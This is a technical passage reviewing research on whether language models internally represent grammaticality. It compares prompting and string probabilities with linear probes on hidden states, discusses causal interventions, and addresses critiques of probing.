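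Asking a model and comparing its probabilities don't succeed on the same sentences, even when both methods are accurate. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on 1,048 sentence pairs. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on probabilities, and larger ones did better when asked. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) suggests that small models do worse when asked because the extra demands of a question hide what they have learned.

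The two methods had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both methods were right 85% of the time and made unrelated errors, they would agree on 74.5% of pairs. A kappa of 0.25 would raise that to about 81%.

Song and colleagues also asked whether a model's answers reveal its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should predict that model's probabilities better than they predict a near-identical model's, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point. They did not. A model's answers about grammar are therefore informative, but they are not reports of its string probabilities.

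### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's hidden state as input. If h is the hidden state for a sentence, the probe calculates

P(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w · h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds the results, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers train w and b on labelled sentences without changing the language model.

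Wang and colleagues trained their probe without human judgments of grammaticality. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and Project Gutenberg's books and labelled them grammatical. A program then damaged copies of them by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Shuffling turned "Have you been reading Spencer?" into "you reading Spencer Have been?". As a check, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to judge 5,000 damaged sentences, and it rated about 94% of them unacceptable.

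They used the hidden state at the last token, usually a full stop, in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table compares the probe with mean log probability on three English benchmarks, including CoLA, a set of single sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and SyntaxGym, a set of syntactic tests. The ranges cover the 95% confidence intervals of all six models.

| Test | Log probability | Probe |
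|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, matched pairs (accuracy) | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, unpaired (AUC) | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA (AUC) | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym (AUC) | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe's lead on unpaired sentences matters more, because string probability is weakest there. Its lead on matched pairs may be partly due to the baseline, since Ide and colleagues found that dividing log probability by length cost 2 to 3 points of accuracy on BLiMP pairs and 9 to 11 points on Chinese ones. The lead also varied by construction. For words like "ever", the probe chose correctly in 80% to 91% of pairs, against 67% to 72% for log probability. For sentences that leave out repeated words, the probe did worse than log probability, at 71% to 78% against 82% to 89%.

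The English-trained probe also worked to some extent in six other languages. On Russian sentences, log probability had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.47, which is worse than chance, while the probe had an AUC of 0.58 to 0.65. Dutch was the clearest exception, with log probability doing better than the probe on matched pairs.

| Model | Dutch pairs, log probability (%) | Dutch pairs, probe (%) | Unpaired AUC, log probability | Unpaired AUC, probe |
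|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75 | 69 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 | 77 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 73 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86 | 84 | 0.63 | 0.73 |

Matching cancels most of the message's contribution to string probability. It helps a probe less if the probe already ignores much of the message. This probe also had to transfer from damaged English to natural Dutch errors. Probes trained on other languages transferred worse than the one trained on English.

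On sentence pairs that differ only in plausibility, the probe did substantially worse than log probability at picking the more plausible sentence, which is the desired result because both sentences are grammatical. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly to moderately with log probability, at 0.09 to 0.47 depending on the model and benchmark. One would expect a weak correlation from a good measure of grammaticality, but random numbers would also correlate weakly, so the correlation is informative only together with the probe's accuracy.

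The hidden states do contain information about probability. A separate probe trained on them to predict mean log probability explained 51% to 73% of its variation. But adding log probability as an extra input to the grammaticality probe did not consistently improve it.

### Setting probability against grammaticality

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states of the grammatical training sentences (μ₁) and of the ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and took the difference:

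θ = μ₁ − μ₀

After centring the hidden states on zero, the probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if θ · h is positive. For example, suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (1, 0.5) for grammatical sentences and (−1, −0.5) for ungrammatical ones. θ would be the difference between these averages, (2, 1). A sentence at (0.4, −0.3) would score 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and count as grammatical.

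They first trained the probe on the textbook and journal sentences that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues had recommended, and tested it on BLiMP. A probe counted as successful on a paradigm if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. The share of the 67 paradigms on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. At ranking matched pairs, the probe was up to 13 points less accurate than string probability in small models, but up to 7 points more accurate in large ones.

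In their most direct test of whether the probes relied on probability, Li and Kim trained them on ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth of those available and grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth. A probe that had only learned to detect probable sentences would then perform at chance or worse on new sentences. But accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model, and rose in some.

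This is strong evidence that the probe isn't just tracking string probability, but weaker evidence that it detects only grammaticality. An ungrammatical sentence can be probable overall and still contain a word that is very surprising in its position, so the probe could be detecting traces of local surprise. Sentences like "The old man the boat" would help distinguish the two explanations, because they are grammatical but contain a very surprising word.

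The controls instead covered properties such as plausibility, truth and how easily a sentence calls up an image. Grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2% of tests for these properties, compared with 55.9% of tests across grammatical paradigms. To remove the overlap, the researchers calculated a difference vector φ for the other properties and subtracted its share from θ:

θ′ = θ − [(θ · φ) / (φ · φ)] φ

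The adjusted probes worked about as well as before. When φ came from other grammaticality probes instead, the adjusted probes failed, which shows that the method can remove a shared signal.

A probe trained on one construction often worked on others. Excluding tests on the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 4 points at the word where the error appears and 2 points at the end of the sentence. Probes detected essentially nothing at the word just before the error, as they should.

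When probes trained on English were tested on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin, their success fell only slightly in the Llama models but drastically in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. The signal is widespread, but accuracy was modest even in English, where successful probes in the five strongest models averaged 66.6% and so misjudged about a third of sentences.

### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

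Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so a successful probe shows only that hidden states correlate with a property, not how the model works. The probe may also have memorised its training data. To check for this, researchers can train it on random labels too and see how much its accuracy drops. Linear probes usually do well on this check because they are too simple to memorise much. Li and Kim's comparison with shuffled labels serves a similar purpose.

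The harder problem is that models store information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the model's task. Wang and colleagues found that even probes restricted to randomly selected neurons performed fairly well, so information related to grammaticality is easy to find, whether or not the model relies on it.

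Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing that information and seeing whether the output changes. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) finds the direction in the hidden state that separates singular from plural and reverses the state along it, which makes the model produce the wrong verb form. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou (2026) found that editing a signal for the structures that tend to follow a verb changed the model's choice of structure, but other signals readable from the same vectors had no causal role in the output. Neither of the 2026 grammaticality studies includes such an intervention. Li and Kim leave causal links between syntactic structure and their grammaticality boundary to future work.

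The probes may also be confounded. Wang and colleagues' random insertions often make sentences nonsensical as well as ungrammatical, although the probe's poor results on plausibility suggest that it did not learn mainly to detect nonsense. Li and Kim note that training text may include language lessons and papers about grammaticality, including the BLiMP paper, so a model could have learned to recognise the kind of sentence that linguists mark as wrong.

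These results bear on Katzir's claim that the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality is "entirely foreign" to language models. Katzir's 2026 slides still list "Correctness vs. likelihood" among architectural considerations. Wang and colleagues say the claim may not hold, while Li and Kim regard it as settled that models can represent the distinction. The probes are good evidence against the claim if it means that nothing inside a model except probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They do not refute it if it means that the model's design gives grammaticality no role of its own, because training rewards only accurate prediction and, in both studies, the researchers supplied the labels that defined the distinction for the probe.

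Learning to predict text might by itself teach a model to track grammaticality. Li and Kim cite the proposal that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so a model predicts better if it tracks which kind of text it is reading. They say it is unclear whether grammatical errors cluster in the same way. It seems likely that they do, for example in essays by learners. Sinha and colleagues found that ungrammatical sentences earlier in a text made models favour the same kind of error afterwards, which suggests that models respond to such clusters. The effect was much weaker when the earlier errors were of a different kind, so models may track particular errors more than ungrammaticality in general.
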